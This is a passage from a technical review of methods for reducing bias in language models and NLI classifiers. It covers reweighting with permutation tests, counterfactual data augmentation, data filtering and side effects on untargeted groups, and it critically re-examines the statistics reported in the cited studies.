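where u and v are the sizes of the usual-label and unusual-label sets, K is the total number of correct answers, c is the number of them in the usual-label set, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that a model is right on all 6 usual-label examples and on 1 of 4 unusual-label ones. Then p is 4/120, or about 0.033. The advantage of this method is that it works on an existing test set, even one with the same skew as the training data.

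| Model and dataset | p-values, original data | p-values, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻²³, 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| RoBERTa-large, QNLI | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 0.37, 0.76, 0.26 |
| RoBERTa-large, QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶, 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM, SNLI | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
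| LSTM, QNLI | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSTM, QQP | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

On SNLI, reweighting weakened the evidence of bias in every run, but the evidence remained overwhelming. On QQP, the results with and without reweighting overlap, and one model trained on reweighted data has a lower p-value than one trained on the original data. On QNLI, the evidence was modest before reweighting and disappeared afterward.

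The LSTMs had no pretraining, so their bias must come from the dataset or from the way such models learn. All of them still show strong evidence of bias after reweighting. Serrano and colleagues describe the LSTM results as a continued rise in p-values, but in their table the p-value for QQP fell from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to about 10⁻⁷⁶², which is stronger evidence of bias than before. Each condition was run only once, so the drop could be due to the random seed.

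The p-values depend on the number of test examples as well as the size of the bias. If we double every number in the small example, the model is right on 12 of 12 and 2 of 8. The accuracies are still 100% and 25%, but p drops from 0.033 to 0.0007. So a change from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁴ on the same test set suggests that the bias shrank, but doesn't show by how much. Anyone repeating the test should also report accuracy on both sets. Even a large difference would not prove that the model relies on the words, because examples with unusual labels may be harder for other reasons.

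### Why bias remained

Part of the explanation may be that the data were still unbalanced. After reweighting, the single-word gap was 0.012 on QNLI, 0.040 on SNLI and 0.047 on QQP, and QNLI was the only dataset on which the fine-tuned models showed no significant bias. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern. The remaining imbalance also doesn't fully explain the SNLI result, since reweighting improved most of the 137 words used in that test, some of them dramatically.

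Serrano and colleagues suggest that bigrams reintroduce the bias. A model that can use pairs of words doesn't need "nobody" on its own if "nobody is" still predicts contradiction. The QNLI results fit this explanation poorly, since the bigram gap rose there but the fine-tuned models still showed no bias.

In the A and B example, a model that fitted the weighted data would call a text positive if it contained only one of the words and negative if it contained both. On the original 60 texts, it would be right on 40 of the 50 with the usual label (positive) and all 10 with the unusual label (negative). This is the reverse of the original bias, and the permutation test would not detect it. Word pairs whose bias was reversed by reweighting therefore cannot explain the bias that remained.

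A possible explanation is that some word pairs still favor the same label as the single word. By Román Jaimes's count, "nobody is" occurs in roughly three quarters of the SNLI contradictions that contain "nobody". The sample of 200 excluded such pairs, so the explanation is plausible, but the bigram figures offered to support it are not good evidence.

A balanced feature can stay available to a model. Joshi and colleagues found that word overlap was at least as easy to detect in a model's internal representation after balancing as before. *When More is Less* (2023) reports a similar problem with medical data from two hospitals. Making a disease equally common at both hospitals removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but the two can still be related once the rest of the input is known. In many cases, a model trained on one hospital's data did better than one trained on balanced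 data from both.

The other explanation from Serrano and colleagues is that examples with unusual labels are too few and sometimes too poor. A larger weight makes the 13 exceptions with "nobody" count for more, but they are still only 13 texts. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) explains why small numbers mislead. Take an irrelevant feature that half of all examples have. The chance that n examples of a class all agree on it is

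2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ

which is 1 for a single example, 1/4 for three and 1/4,096 for thirteen. A dataset has so many words and pairs that some will match by accident, and heavy weights tell the model to take those matches seriously.

SNLI was built from photo captions, which rarely reveal anyone's favorite thing, so hypotheses with "favorite" are nearly always neutral. Serrano and colleagues suspect that some of the exceptions are bad examples, and reweighting magnifies any mistakes among them. If the weights balanced the labels exactly, one mislabelled "nobody" example would count as much as 364 contradictions.

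A later experiment supports the concern about variety, though it balanced classes instead of words. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic comments in a dataset where one class was 7.85 times as large as the other. When they gave the smaller class more weight, accuracy on the group of comments the model classified least accurately eventually became no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on a few heavily weighted examples, and stopping training early appeared to limit it.

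### Weights that fade during training

A rival explanation is that the bias returns because the weights stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The models favored the heavier class early in training, but their predictions later became similar whatever the weights.

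Weights matter when a model has to make mistakes somewhere, because they determine which mistakes are cheapest. A network that can fit every training example faces no such choice. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this for a simple case, a linear model with parameters θ, more parameters than examples, and squared error as the loss. Each training step changes θ as follows, where x_i is the input, y_i the correct output, f(x_i) the model's output and η the step size:

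θ ← θ − η Σ q_i x_i (f(x_i) − y_i)

1. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs to θ, whatever the weights are.
2. Only certain values of θ can be reached from the starting point in this way.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), exactly one of those values fits all the examples.
4. If training brings the error down to zero, it must end at that value. The weights change the route but not the destination.

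They extend the result to very wide neural networks. But their theorem describes the limit of endless training, and ordinary fine-tuning stops long before that.

Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, instead attribute the fading to losses such as cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimize, and show that a loss with a different shape restores the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton report that penalizing large parameters also helps somewhat. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated their experiments on a small scale with toy data and images. The effect of the weights faded again, and the penalty made a difference only when the training classes were the same size.

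Fading can explain at most part of what happened in the 2023 experiment. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most unevenly weighted models took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas Serrano and colleagues stopped at 15. The weights in the 2023 experiment evidently still had some effect, since the p-values on SNLI and QNLI moved in the right direction in every run. Repeating the permutation test after each epoch would show whether the bias returns during training. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples from one class had a lasting effect on predictions where weighting had none, which is a reason to consider changing the data instead of weighting them.

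### Reweighting since 2023

Some newer methods choose the weights without a list of words. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, first trained a model to guess SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. The more confident that model is about an example, the less the example counts when the main model trains:

w = 1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε)

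where ε is a small constant. With ELECTRA-Small as the main model, accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%. Agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

This is weak evidence. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, and the experiment that compares different exponents is a simulation. The measure is also hard to interpret. A perfect main model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly when the hypothesis-only model was right, so the ideal level of agreement is the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, not zero.

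The method also does not balance the labels of a word. Confidence here is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, correct or not. The model would probably give contradiction as high a probability for the 13 exceptions with "nobody" as for the 2,368 real contradictions. All of them would lose weight together, and the share of contradictions would stay near 99.5%. Reducing the influence of suspicious examples can still be useful, but anyone with a target for p(label | word) would need to recompute that probability with the new weights.

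Developers of large language models usually use reweighting to improve general performance. *DataFlex* (2026) reviews methods that give more weight to examples with a high loss, or to examples that resemble a chosen validation set. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) weights individual tokens while fine-tuning models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. A word's TF-IDF score is high if the word is frequent in one document and rare in the others. None of these weights depends on whether a word is evenly spread across labels or groups, so these experiments do not test whether balancing single words also unbalances pairs of words in models of this size.

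## Swapping and removing words in the training text

Swapping group words, such as replacing "he" with "she", can supply sentences that a corpus lacks, like ones about female carpenters. Deleting sentences can also even out the counts, but neither deletion nor reweighting can supply missing sentences.

### From a word list to a new corpus

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). With its later variants, the procedure is:

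1. Make a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen".
2. Find the sentences that contain a listed word.
3. Copy each of them, replacing every listed word with its partner.
4. Keep the original next to the copy, or discard it.
5. Check the copies for grammar, names and facts.
6. Train a model from scratch on the new corpus, or continue training an existing one.

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 propose words for the list and a person check them. They accepted only words that name a group directly and belong to no other group. They excluded "nurse" from the words for women because it is only associated with them, and "manager" from the words for men because it is ambiguous. Their final gender list has 142 pairs.

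They measure the imbalance between M groups as

DR = ½ Σ | (words for group i) / (words for all groups) − 1/M |

In a sample of web text, news and Wikipedia, DR for gender was 0.216, meaning 71.6% of the gendered words were male. (The paper gives the maximum as 1/M, but that is true only for two groups. For M groups it is 1 − 1/M.) Once the list had 30 words, adding rarer ones changed the score by less than 0.00001. Swapping needs a longer list than counting does, because a single missing pair can make a sentence wrong. If the list lacks "actress", "She is an actress" becomes "He is an actress".

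### Augmentation, substitution and filtering

The sentence "He said that his brother is an engineer" has three male words and no female ones. Augmentation adds "She said that her sister is an engineer", so the corpus now has three of each. Substitution replaces the first sentence with the second, which leaves three female words and no male ones. Filtering deletes the sentence, which removes the three male words and a mention of an engineer. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package, calls augmentation "two-sided CDA" and substitution "one-sided CDA".

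The table applies each procedure to an invented corpus of 100 sentences about engineers, each with one pronoun.

| Procedure | Sentences | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Augmentation: add a swapped copy of every sentence | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Substitution: swap every sentence | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Substitution: swap each sentence with probability ½ | 100 | about 50 | about 50 |
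| Substitution: swap each "he" sentence with probability ½ | 100 | about 40 | about 60 |
| Filtering: delete 60 "he" sentences | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Swapping every sentence reverses the imbalance. The baseline used by Görge and colleagues swaps half of the majority's sentences, which is too many in this example, where the majority's share is 80%. If the majority's share is s, swapping each of its sentences with probability (s − ½)/s gives an even split, and that probability is 0.375 here. Görge and colleagues' improved version estimates how many sentences need to change.

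Augmentation balances both frequency and co-occurrence. As *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) points out, "she" then occurs with "doctor" exactly as often as "he" does. But the split is always 50/50, so augmentation doesn't suit someone who wants the pronouns used with "carpenter" to reflect the real workforce.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) object in *It's All in the Name* that duplication gives a corpus unnatural statistics, because almost every word occurs an even number of times and hardly any word occurs only once. They prefer to apply the swap to each whole document with a probability of one half, so that a person's gender stays the same throughout the document.

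### Pronouns and names

Even in English, a program that swaps pronouns has to distinguish the possessive "her" from the object "her", so that "Her teacher was proud of her" becomes "His teacher was proud of him".

The grammar-aware version of the 2018 method leaves a pronoun alone when it refers to a named person, so that Elizabeth doesn't become a "he". Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that this can strengthen a bias. In their example, augmentation would copy a text about Tom, "a successful and powerful executive", without changing "he". The share of "he" near "executive" then stays high while the share elsewhere falls, so "executive" becomes more strongly male relative to other words than it was before.

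Their solution is to swap names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US records and paired names that were similar in both frequency and how strongly they indicate gender. If "Taylor" were paired with "John", for example, a male Taylor would be replaced with another man. If "James" were paired with the much rarer "Sybil", "Sybil" would appear mostly in contexts written about men and come to indicate men.

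They tested this on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the association of men with maths and women with art had an effect size of 1.64, where 0 is neutral. Plain CDA reduced it only to 1.58, while random substitution with paired names reduced it to 1.05. Plain CDA also increased a similar bias about arts and sciences, from 1.51 to 1.66. These embeddings are much simpler than current language models, but they are learned from the same kinds of word statistics.

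### Training from scratch: the BabyLM study

Training a model from scratch on a swapped corpus takes a lot of compute, so most researchers continue training an existing one. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reduces the compute needed by using a small masked-token model similar to BERT. The model trains on 100 million words in about 30 GPU-hours, compared with over 500 for BERT.

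Their bias measure averages the scores on StereoSet's within-sentence items and on CrowS-Pairs, which compares pairs of whole sentences. A score of 50 is neutral on both. Their performance measure averages scores on three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

Male words made up 2.07% of the corpus and female words 1.03%. Adding a swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word enlarged the corpus by about 59%. The model trained on this larger corpus learned some aspects of language more slowly at first, but its final performance was close to the original model's and it was clearly less biased. Runs with four random seeds gave similar curves.

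As a control for counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), Trhlik and colleagues duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences without swapping any words. Performance dropped as much as with CDA, but bias fell only slightly. More capable models tend to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 between performance and bias across nine BabyLM models, so without this control a method could appear to reduce bias just by making the model worse.

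The control also rules out repetition and corpus size as the main causes of the reduction in bias. All models trained for the same number of steps, so a corpus 59% larger meant about 12.6 passes through the text instead of 20. The control had the same reduction in passes, but its bias did not fall as much.

The control did not fully isolate the effect of the swap. CDA copies only sentences with gendered words, which raises those sentences' share of the corpus from about 59% to 74% if all sentences are of similar length. The control duplicates sentences at random, which leaves that share unchanged. A stricter control would duplicate the gendered sentences without swapping the words.

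The same study tested other changes to the corpus:

- **Deleting toxic sentences.** Removing the 3.39% of sentences labelled toxic or hateful reduced bias significantly and performance slightly. Removing as many non-toxic sentences hurt performance equally but did not reduce bias as much.
- **Rewriting toxic sentences.** When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote them instead, performance rose slightly but bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model brought in biases of its own.
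- **Changing people at random.** A language model rewrote passages so that the people in them had a randomly chosen gender or race. This is a form of substitution, and it changed 84.9% of the passages. It reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved performance.

Researchers also debiased models that were already trained, including BERT. CDA reduced bias more when it swapped gender words than when it swapped racial terms. Substitution also worked, but it modestly reduced performance. A training loss designed to neutralise stereotypes reduced both bias and performance the most. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had a weaker effect.

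Trhlik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between BERT and their small model in how these methods shifted bias and performance. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the statistic, a canonical correlation, weights the two measures to make the models agree as closely as possible, and there were only a handful of methods. BERT is also an old model, so the results can suggest what to try on larger models but aren't evidence about frontier systems.

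### Continuing to train an existing model

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued the pretraining of BERT on news sentences that contain a gendered pronoun and one of 60 occupations. With the swapped copies, there were fewer than 7,000 sentences. They measured bias by having the model fill in the pronoun in 51 sentences, such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer", for each occupation:

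MALoR = average over occupations of | average over sentences of log₂ [ P(he) / P(she) ] |

A score of 0 is neutral, and a score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other. The smaller version of BERT went from 1.27 to 0.08, so the typical ratio fell from 2.4 to less than 1.1.

That is a large drop, but the test used the same 60 occupations as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the model became more neutral about other jobs. Hossain and colleagues also didn't compare it with a model trained further on the unswapped sentences, so some of the drop could come from the extra training itself.

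Training on swapped sentences can damage a model's language ability. To address this, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, swapped the gender words in a news corpus and then used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rephrase each sentence with more context. They discarded the 30% of sentences whose meaning was most uncertain to the model they wanted to debias, and fine-tuned that model on the rest. The table gives the StereoSet scores for gender.

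| Model | Training | SS | LMS | iCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 |
| | CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 |
| | context-aware CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 |
| GPT-2 | none | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 |
| | CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 |
| | context-aware CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 |

Plain counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) improved BERT's stereotype score (SS) by 1.4 points but lowered its language modeling score (LMS) by 11, so its combined score (iCAT) fell. The context-aware version avoided most of the LMS loss. Its advantage over plain CDA in SS is much smaller, about one point in each model.

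Parihar and colleagues also looked at GPT-2's next-word predictions. They cut StereoSet sentences off before the blank, ranked about 200 gendered words by probability, and counted the male and female words among the top 20. Before debiasing, the most common result was 7 male and 13 female words. After either kind of CDA, it was 8 male and 12 female.

An even split would be 10 and 10, so debiasing moved the typical count by one word. Parihar and colleagues describe this as less skew towards male words, but female words were in the majority and the number of male words rose. The count also ignores each word's probability, so a male word with a probability of 90% would count the same as a female word with 0.1%.

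### Sentences that swapping spoils

One example in the paper by Hossain and colleagues mentions Timothy Geithner, a former US treasury secretary. The swapped copy renames him "Cynthia Geithner", a treasury secretary who never existed, and changes "this guy" to "this feminine". A model trained on the copy may learn both the factual error and the linguistic one.

To avoid creating false sentences, Görge and colleagues leave any sentence that contains a year or a political or historical keyword unchanged, so these sentences keep whatever imbalance they had. In the others, a language model chooses 80% of the replacement words, and the rest are chosen at random for variety. A language model then checks the grammar and the facts.

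Many groups have no obvious opposite. Balancing five religions by augmentation would require four altered copies of each sentence about one of them. Some copies would make little sense, such as "The Muslim family fasted during Ramadan" with "Muslim" changed to "Buddhist". The groups' vocabularies also differ in size. Görge and colleagues list 75 words for Islam and 18 for Buddhism. For age, they list 83 words for young people and 81 for old people but only 19 for the middle-aged, because words such as "parent" fit several ages.

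In languages with grammatical gender, other words in the sentence may have to change along with the listed ones. In Maltese, "he works" is "hu jaħdem" and "she works" is "hi taħdem", so a program that swaps only the pronoun produces the ungrammatical "hi jaħdem". Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, applied CDA to 411,000 sentences with a list of 193 Maltese word pairs. They dropped some English pairs because Maltese has no equivalent or uses the same word for two English ones. The program altered 17.4% of the sentences, and 25.5% of a sample of 200 altered sentences had grammatical errors. At that rate, the corpus would contain about 18,000 faulty sentences.

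Galea and Borg still found CDA the most effective of the four methods they tried on Maltese models. Their results are more mixed than that suggests:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, before | CrowS-Pairs, after | SEAT, before | SEAT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTu (Maltese) | 55.40 | 49.19 | 0.530 | 0.460 |
| mBERTu (multilingual, with extra Maltese) | 51.20 | 48.83 | 0.540 | 0.462 |
| BERT (English) | 60.50 | 55.60 | 0.620 | 0.752 |

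The paper treats a lower CrowS-Pairs score as better, but 50 is neutral. Measured by distance from 50, BERTu improved a great deal, while mBERTu barely changed, going from 1.20 above neutral to 1.17 below it. On SEAT, which measures associations in a model's internal representations of sentences, the English model became more biased.

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a more suitable method for such languages, which changes the endings of all the affected words in a sentence. The method requires a grammatical analysis of each sentence, so it is harder to apply to a language with few software tools.

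### Filtering the data without fixing the model

Filtering avoids these problems because it creates no new text. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether filtering also removes bias from a model. They used 86,000 tweets labelled toxic or not. Swear words and mentions of minorities were more common in the toxic tweets, so a model could learn to flag harmless tweets that contain them.

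They kept a third of the training tweets, chosen in different ways, and trained RoBERTa-large on each selection. During training, a model has little confidence in the correct label for "hard" tweets and high confidence for "easy" ones. For each type of word, the table shows its correlation with the toxic label in the data and the trained model's false positive rate, which is the share of non-toxic tweets containing such words that the model flagged.

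| Training tweets | Swear words: correlation | Swear words: false positives | Minority mentions: correlation | Minority mentions: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.672 | 64.7% | 0.045 | 10.2% |
| random third | 0.668 | 67.2% | 0.035 | 9.3% |
| hard third | 0.585 | 62.0% | 0.008 | 6.3% |
| easy third | 0.772 | 60.3% | 0.077 | 5.9% |

Keeping the hard tweets removed most of the correlation for minority mentions, but the model still wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless tweets with such mentions. The easy tweets had the strongest correlations, yet the model trained on them had the fewest false positives. That model was also worse at recognising toxic tweets with these mentions, which may partly explain why it had fewer false positives. Either way, the correlation in the data poorly predicted the model's bias.

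Filtering did even less to reduce racial bias. On a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race, the original model flagged 12.6% of those by Black authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. After training on the hard tweets, the ratio rose to 1.84. Zhou and colleagues assume that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

Correcting labels worked better than deleting tweets. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier found the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as non-toxic. This changed only 954 labels but lowered the ratio to 1.53. They advise against using GPT-3 this way in practice, partly because its training data probably contained little African American English. Still, the result suggests that part of the bias came from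 the annotators' judgements, which filtering by difficulty does not correct.

Görge and colleagues combined the two approaches, filtering out strongly worded stereotypes and then swapping group words to balance the rest. This made the text less biased by their measures, but the models they fine-tuned on it, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, did not consistently do better on bias tests. They also criticise earlier studies for ignoring the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can change a model's scores even when the text has not been debiased. Testing a swapped or filtered corpus therefore requires a comparison model trained in the same way on the original text.

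## Checking the groups that were not targeted

Even with a proper comparison model, a researcher who tests only the targeted bias will miss changes in other biases. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) edited Wikipedia text to reduce stereotypes about one group or category at a time, then measured stereotypes about six groups. They conclude that such edits often increase stereotyping of other groups. Their tables show many increases but even more decreases, and chance could explain most of the examples they give.

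### One edit, six groups

The six groups were women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. Zheng and colleagues edited a June 2023 copy of English Wikipedia in three ways. They removed the sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotyping the target group, removed every sentence that mentioned the group, or swapped the groups within a category, such as men and women. A language model wrote the replacements for race and religion. Three experts checked 100 samples, and 96 of the samples had approval from at least two of them.

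The two removal methods had six possible targets each and swapping had three categories, which makes 15 edited corpora. The researchers used each corpus both to pretrain models and to train existing models further. They call this further training post-training, but it is different from the stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. They repeated everything with 5% of the text.

The models were TinyBERT, a masked-token model with 14 million parameters, and the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million. GPT-2's pretraining failed when it used only 5% of the text, which left seven combinations of model, stage and data size, or 105 debiased models. All of them are tiny by current standards. The one larger model was LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023, which Zheng and colleagues trained on a single corpus.

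The researchers scored the models on StereoSet's within-sentence items, where 50 is neutral. They count any move away from 50 in an untargeted group's score as a side effect, even if the model now favors anti-stereotypes. The table applies this rule to the models trained on the full corpus after either kind of removal.

| Model and stage | Targeted scores closer to 50 | Untargeted scores closer to 50 | Untargeted, unchanged | Untargeted, farther from 50 |
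|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, pretraining | 10 of 12 | 38 of 60 | 1 | 21 |
| TinyBERT, post-training | 10 of 11 | 39 of 55 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-2, pretraining | 12 of 12 | 42 of 60 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-2, post-training | 11 of 12 | 16 of 60 | 12 | 32 |

(These counts leave out one TinyBERT model, because the appendix gives it exactly the same scores as another model.)

The targeted score moved closer to 50 in 43 of 47 cases. The untargeted scores moved farther from 50 in 86 of 235 cases (37%) and closer in 135 (57%). Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones only in GPT-2's post-training, where just 4 of the 32 harmful changes exceeded one point.

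Other studies also report effects in both directions. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that debiasing only for gender and race also improved scores for religion, nationality and physical appearance. Chand and colleagues found harmful side effects from methods that don't change the training data.

Zheng and colleagues found that removing every mention of women in pretraining lowered TinyBERT's female score from 51.53 to 47.78. They describe this as a reduction in stereotyping, but the score ended farther from neutral than it began.

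### Harmful and helpful cases

When Zheng and colleagues removed stereotypes about men from the pretraining text, TinyBERT's female score rose from 51.53 to 51.89. The score for Black people rose much more, from 53.17 to 56.51. Removing every mention of Muslims raised the Christian score from 60.19 to 61.42.

Some shifts involve stereotypes that StereoSet does not cover, such as the stereotype of men as heavy drinkers. In the sentence "That man went to the store to buy ___", the TinyBERT model pretrained without stereotypes about white people ranked "food" above "alcohol". Zheng and colleagues picked this sentence as an illustration, so it shows that such shifts can occur but not how common they are.

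Pretraining GPT-2 on text with swapped gender words is the clearest case of debiasing that also helped untargeted groups. The model's bias scores fell for all six groups, including the four unrelated to gender. Swapping gender words in post-training had less consistent effects.

| Group | Pretraining: unedited text | Pretraining: swapped text | Post-training: unedited text | Post-training: swapped text |
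|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 56.27 | 52.91 | 61.08 | 58.26 |
| Men | 56.97 | 55.42 | 63.21 | 62.66 |
| Black people | 55.59 | 55.39 | 55.21 | 53.59 |
| White people | 54.14 | 53.91 | 57.37 | 57.58 |
| Christians | 60.27 | 59.13 | 60.32 | 62.70 |
| Muslims | 55.99 | 55.61 | 65.04 | 60.72 |

Even the pretraining result has drawbacks. The language modelling score dropped from 83.32 to 81.47, so iCAT barely changed. On CrowS-Pairs, the gender score fell from 51.15 to 40.46, from slightly above the neutral score of 50 to well below it.

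The results of the two tests conflict even more for GPT-2 pretrained without mentions of Christians. Its StereoSet score for Christians improved from 60.27 to 54.32, while its CrowS-Pairs score for religion worsened from 43.81 to 68.57.

Zheng and colleagues removed every mention of women from the text and trained LLaMA-2-7B further on what remained. The female score fell from 70.72 to 66.30, while the Black score rose from 64.14 to 65.43 and the Christian score from 69.75 to 71.03. The scores for men and white people also fell, and the Muslim score fell from 59.50 to 55.50. These changes are relative to LLaMA-2 before this training, so some of them may come from the extra Wikipedia text and not from removing the mentions of women.

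### Conflicting accounts of the Christian score

Zheng and colleagues report that TinyBERT pretrained without mentions of women became less stereotyped about all six groups, but a paragraph later they report that the same model became more stereotyped about Christians. Their appendix supports the first claim, since the Christian score fell from 60.19 to 56.57. The increase occurred in post-training, from 56.53 to 60.10.

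The table follows this effect through every setting, along with the effect on women of removing stereotypes about men.

| Model, stage and share of the text | Christian score after removing mentions of women | Female score after removing stereotypes about men |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, pretraining, 100% | 60.19 → 56.57 | 51.53 → 51.89 |
| TinyBERT, pretraining, 5% | 56.57 → 52.91 | 51.73 → 48.70 |
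| GPT-2, pretraining, 100% | 60.27 → 54.28 | 56.27 → 55.52 |
| TinyBERT, post-training, 100% | 56.53 → 60.10 | 53.08 → 53.82 |
| TinyBERT, post-training, 5% | 58.82 → 61.24 | 52.93 → 52.70 |
| GPT-2, post-training, 100% | 60.32 → 60.32 | 61.08 → 61.89 |
| GPT-2, post-training, 5% | 65.08 → 63.89 | 62.09 → 62.37 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, post-training | 69.75 → 71.03 | – |

Removing mentions of women lowered the Christian score in all three pretraining settings. In post-training, the score rose three times, fell once and stayed the same once. Removing stereotypes about men raised the female score in four of seven settings, by at most 0.81 points, which is about what we would expect if the edit had no effect on women.

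Another mismatch affects the explanation of side effects. Removing stereotypes about one group may also remove some about another because the two overlap, but Zheng and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. They report that removing stereotypes about men reduced TinyBERT's stereotyping of Christians, while removing those about Christians increased its stereotyping of men. In their table, however, removing stereotypes about men left the Christian score unchanged at 60.19, and removing those about Christians lowered the male score from 51.80 to 49.67, so the example doesn't count against overlap.

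They also argue that swapping two groups cannot change the proportion of stereotypes about a third. Even if that is true, swapping can change which words occur near the third group's name. For instance, changing "a Black Christian" to "a white Christian" also changes the statistics for "Christian". Counting these co-occurrences before and after the edit would show whether they changed enough to matter.

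### What attention rollout can show

Zheng and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models by examining attention, which mixes information between tokens in models such as BERT and GPT-2. In each layer, a matrix of weights determines how much information each position takes from the others. After a few layers, every position holds a mixture of information from different tokens, so the weights in a single layer no longer show which input words matter.

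Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to trace these mixtures back to the input. A layer has several sets of attention weights, which they average into one matrix W. The layer also passes its input along unchanged, so they give half the weight to the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout is the product of these matrices over all L layers:

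R = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

Suppose there are two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, position 1 takes 10% of its content from token 2, and position 2 takes 80% from token 2. In the second layer, position 1 takes 80% from itself and 20% from position 2. Token 2's share of position 1 is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Zheng and colleagues computed rollout on StereoSet sentences for each debiased model and its base model. The differences were small, with a largest Pearson distance of 0.0061, where 0 would mean that the two patterns were perfectly correlated. The differences also did not correspond to the changes in scores. In the TinyBERT model pretrained without stereotypes about men, the distance was 0.00128 for sentences about women and 0.00130 for sentences about Black people, though the score for Black people had risen nine times as much as the score for women.

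This is evidence that the side effects do not come from large changes in what the models attend to, but it doesn't show that the models process the sentences as before. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) points out that rollout omits several parts of a transformer, including the value projections, which determine what information each token passes on. A debiased model could attend to "girls" as much as before and still get different information from the word.

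Rollout is also the same whichever answer the model prefers, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image models. A small change inside the model may change the stereotype score. If two options have almost equal probability, a slight shift reverses their order, and the item counts fully for the other side.

It is also unclear what counts as a small shift. The largest Spearman distance, which compares rankings, was 0.30. If this distance is one minus the correlation, the rank correlation was only 0.70. Comparing two models trained on the same unedited text with different random seeds would show how much the rankings vary without any debiasing.

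The method is less reliable for GPT-2 than for TinyBERT. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on models that use context from both directions. They warn that in models like GPT-2, which use only preceding context, it favors the earliest tokens unless one corrects for this. *AtMan* (2023) applied an adapted version to a generative model on a question-answering test and reported an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for its own method.

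### The sampling error of a stereotype score

StereoSet's items are a sample of the many sentences that people could have written about a group, and a different sample would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a test of n independent items, each scored 0 or 1. In percentage points, where p is the share of stereotypical choices, it is

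SE = 100 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

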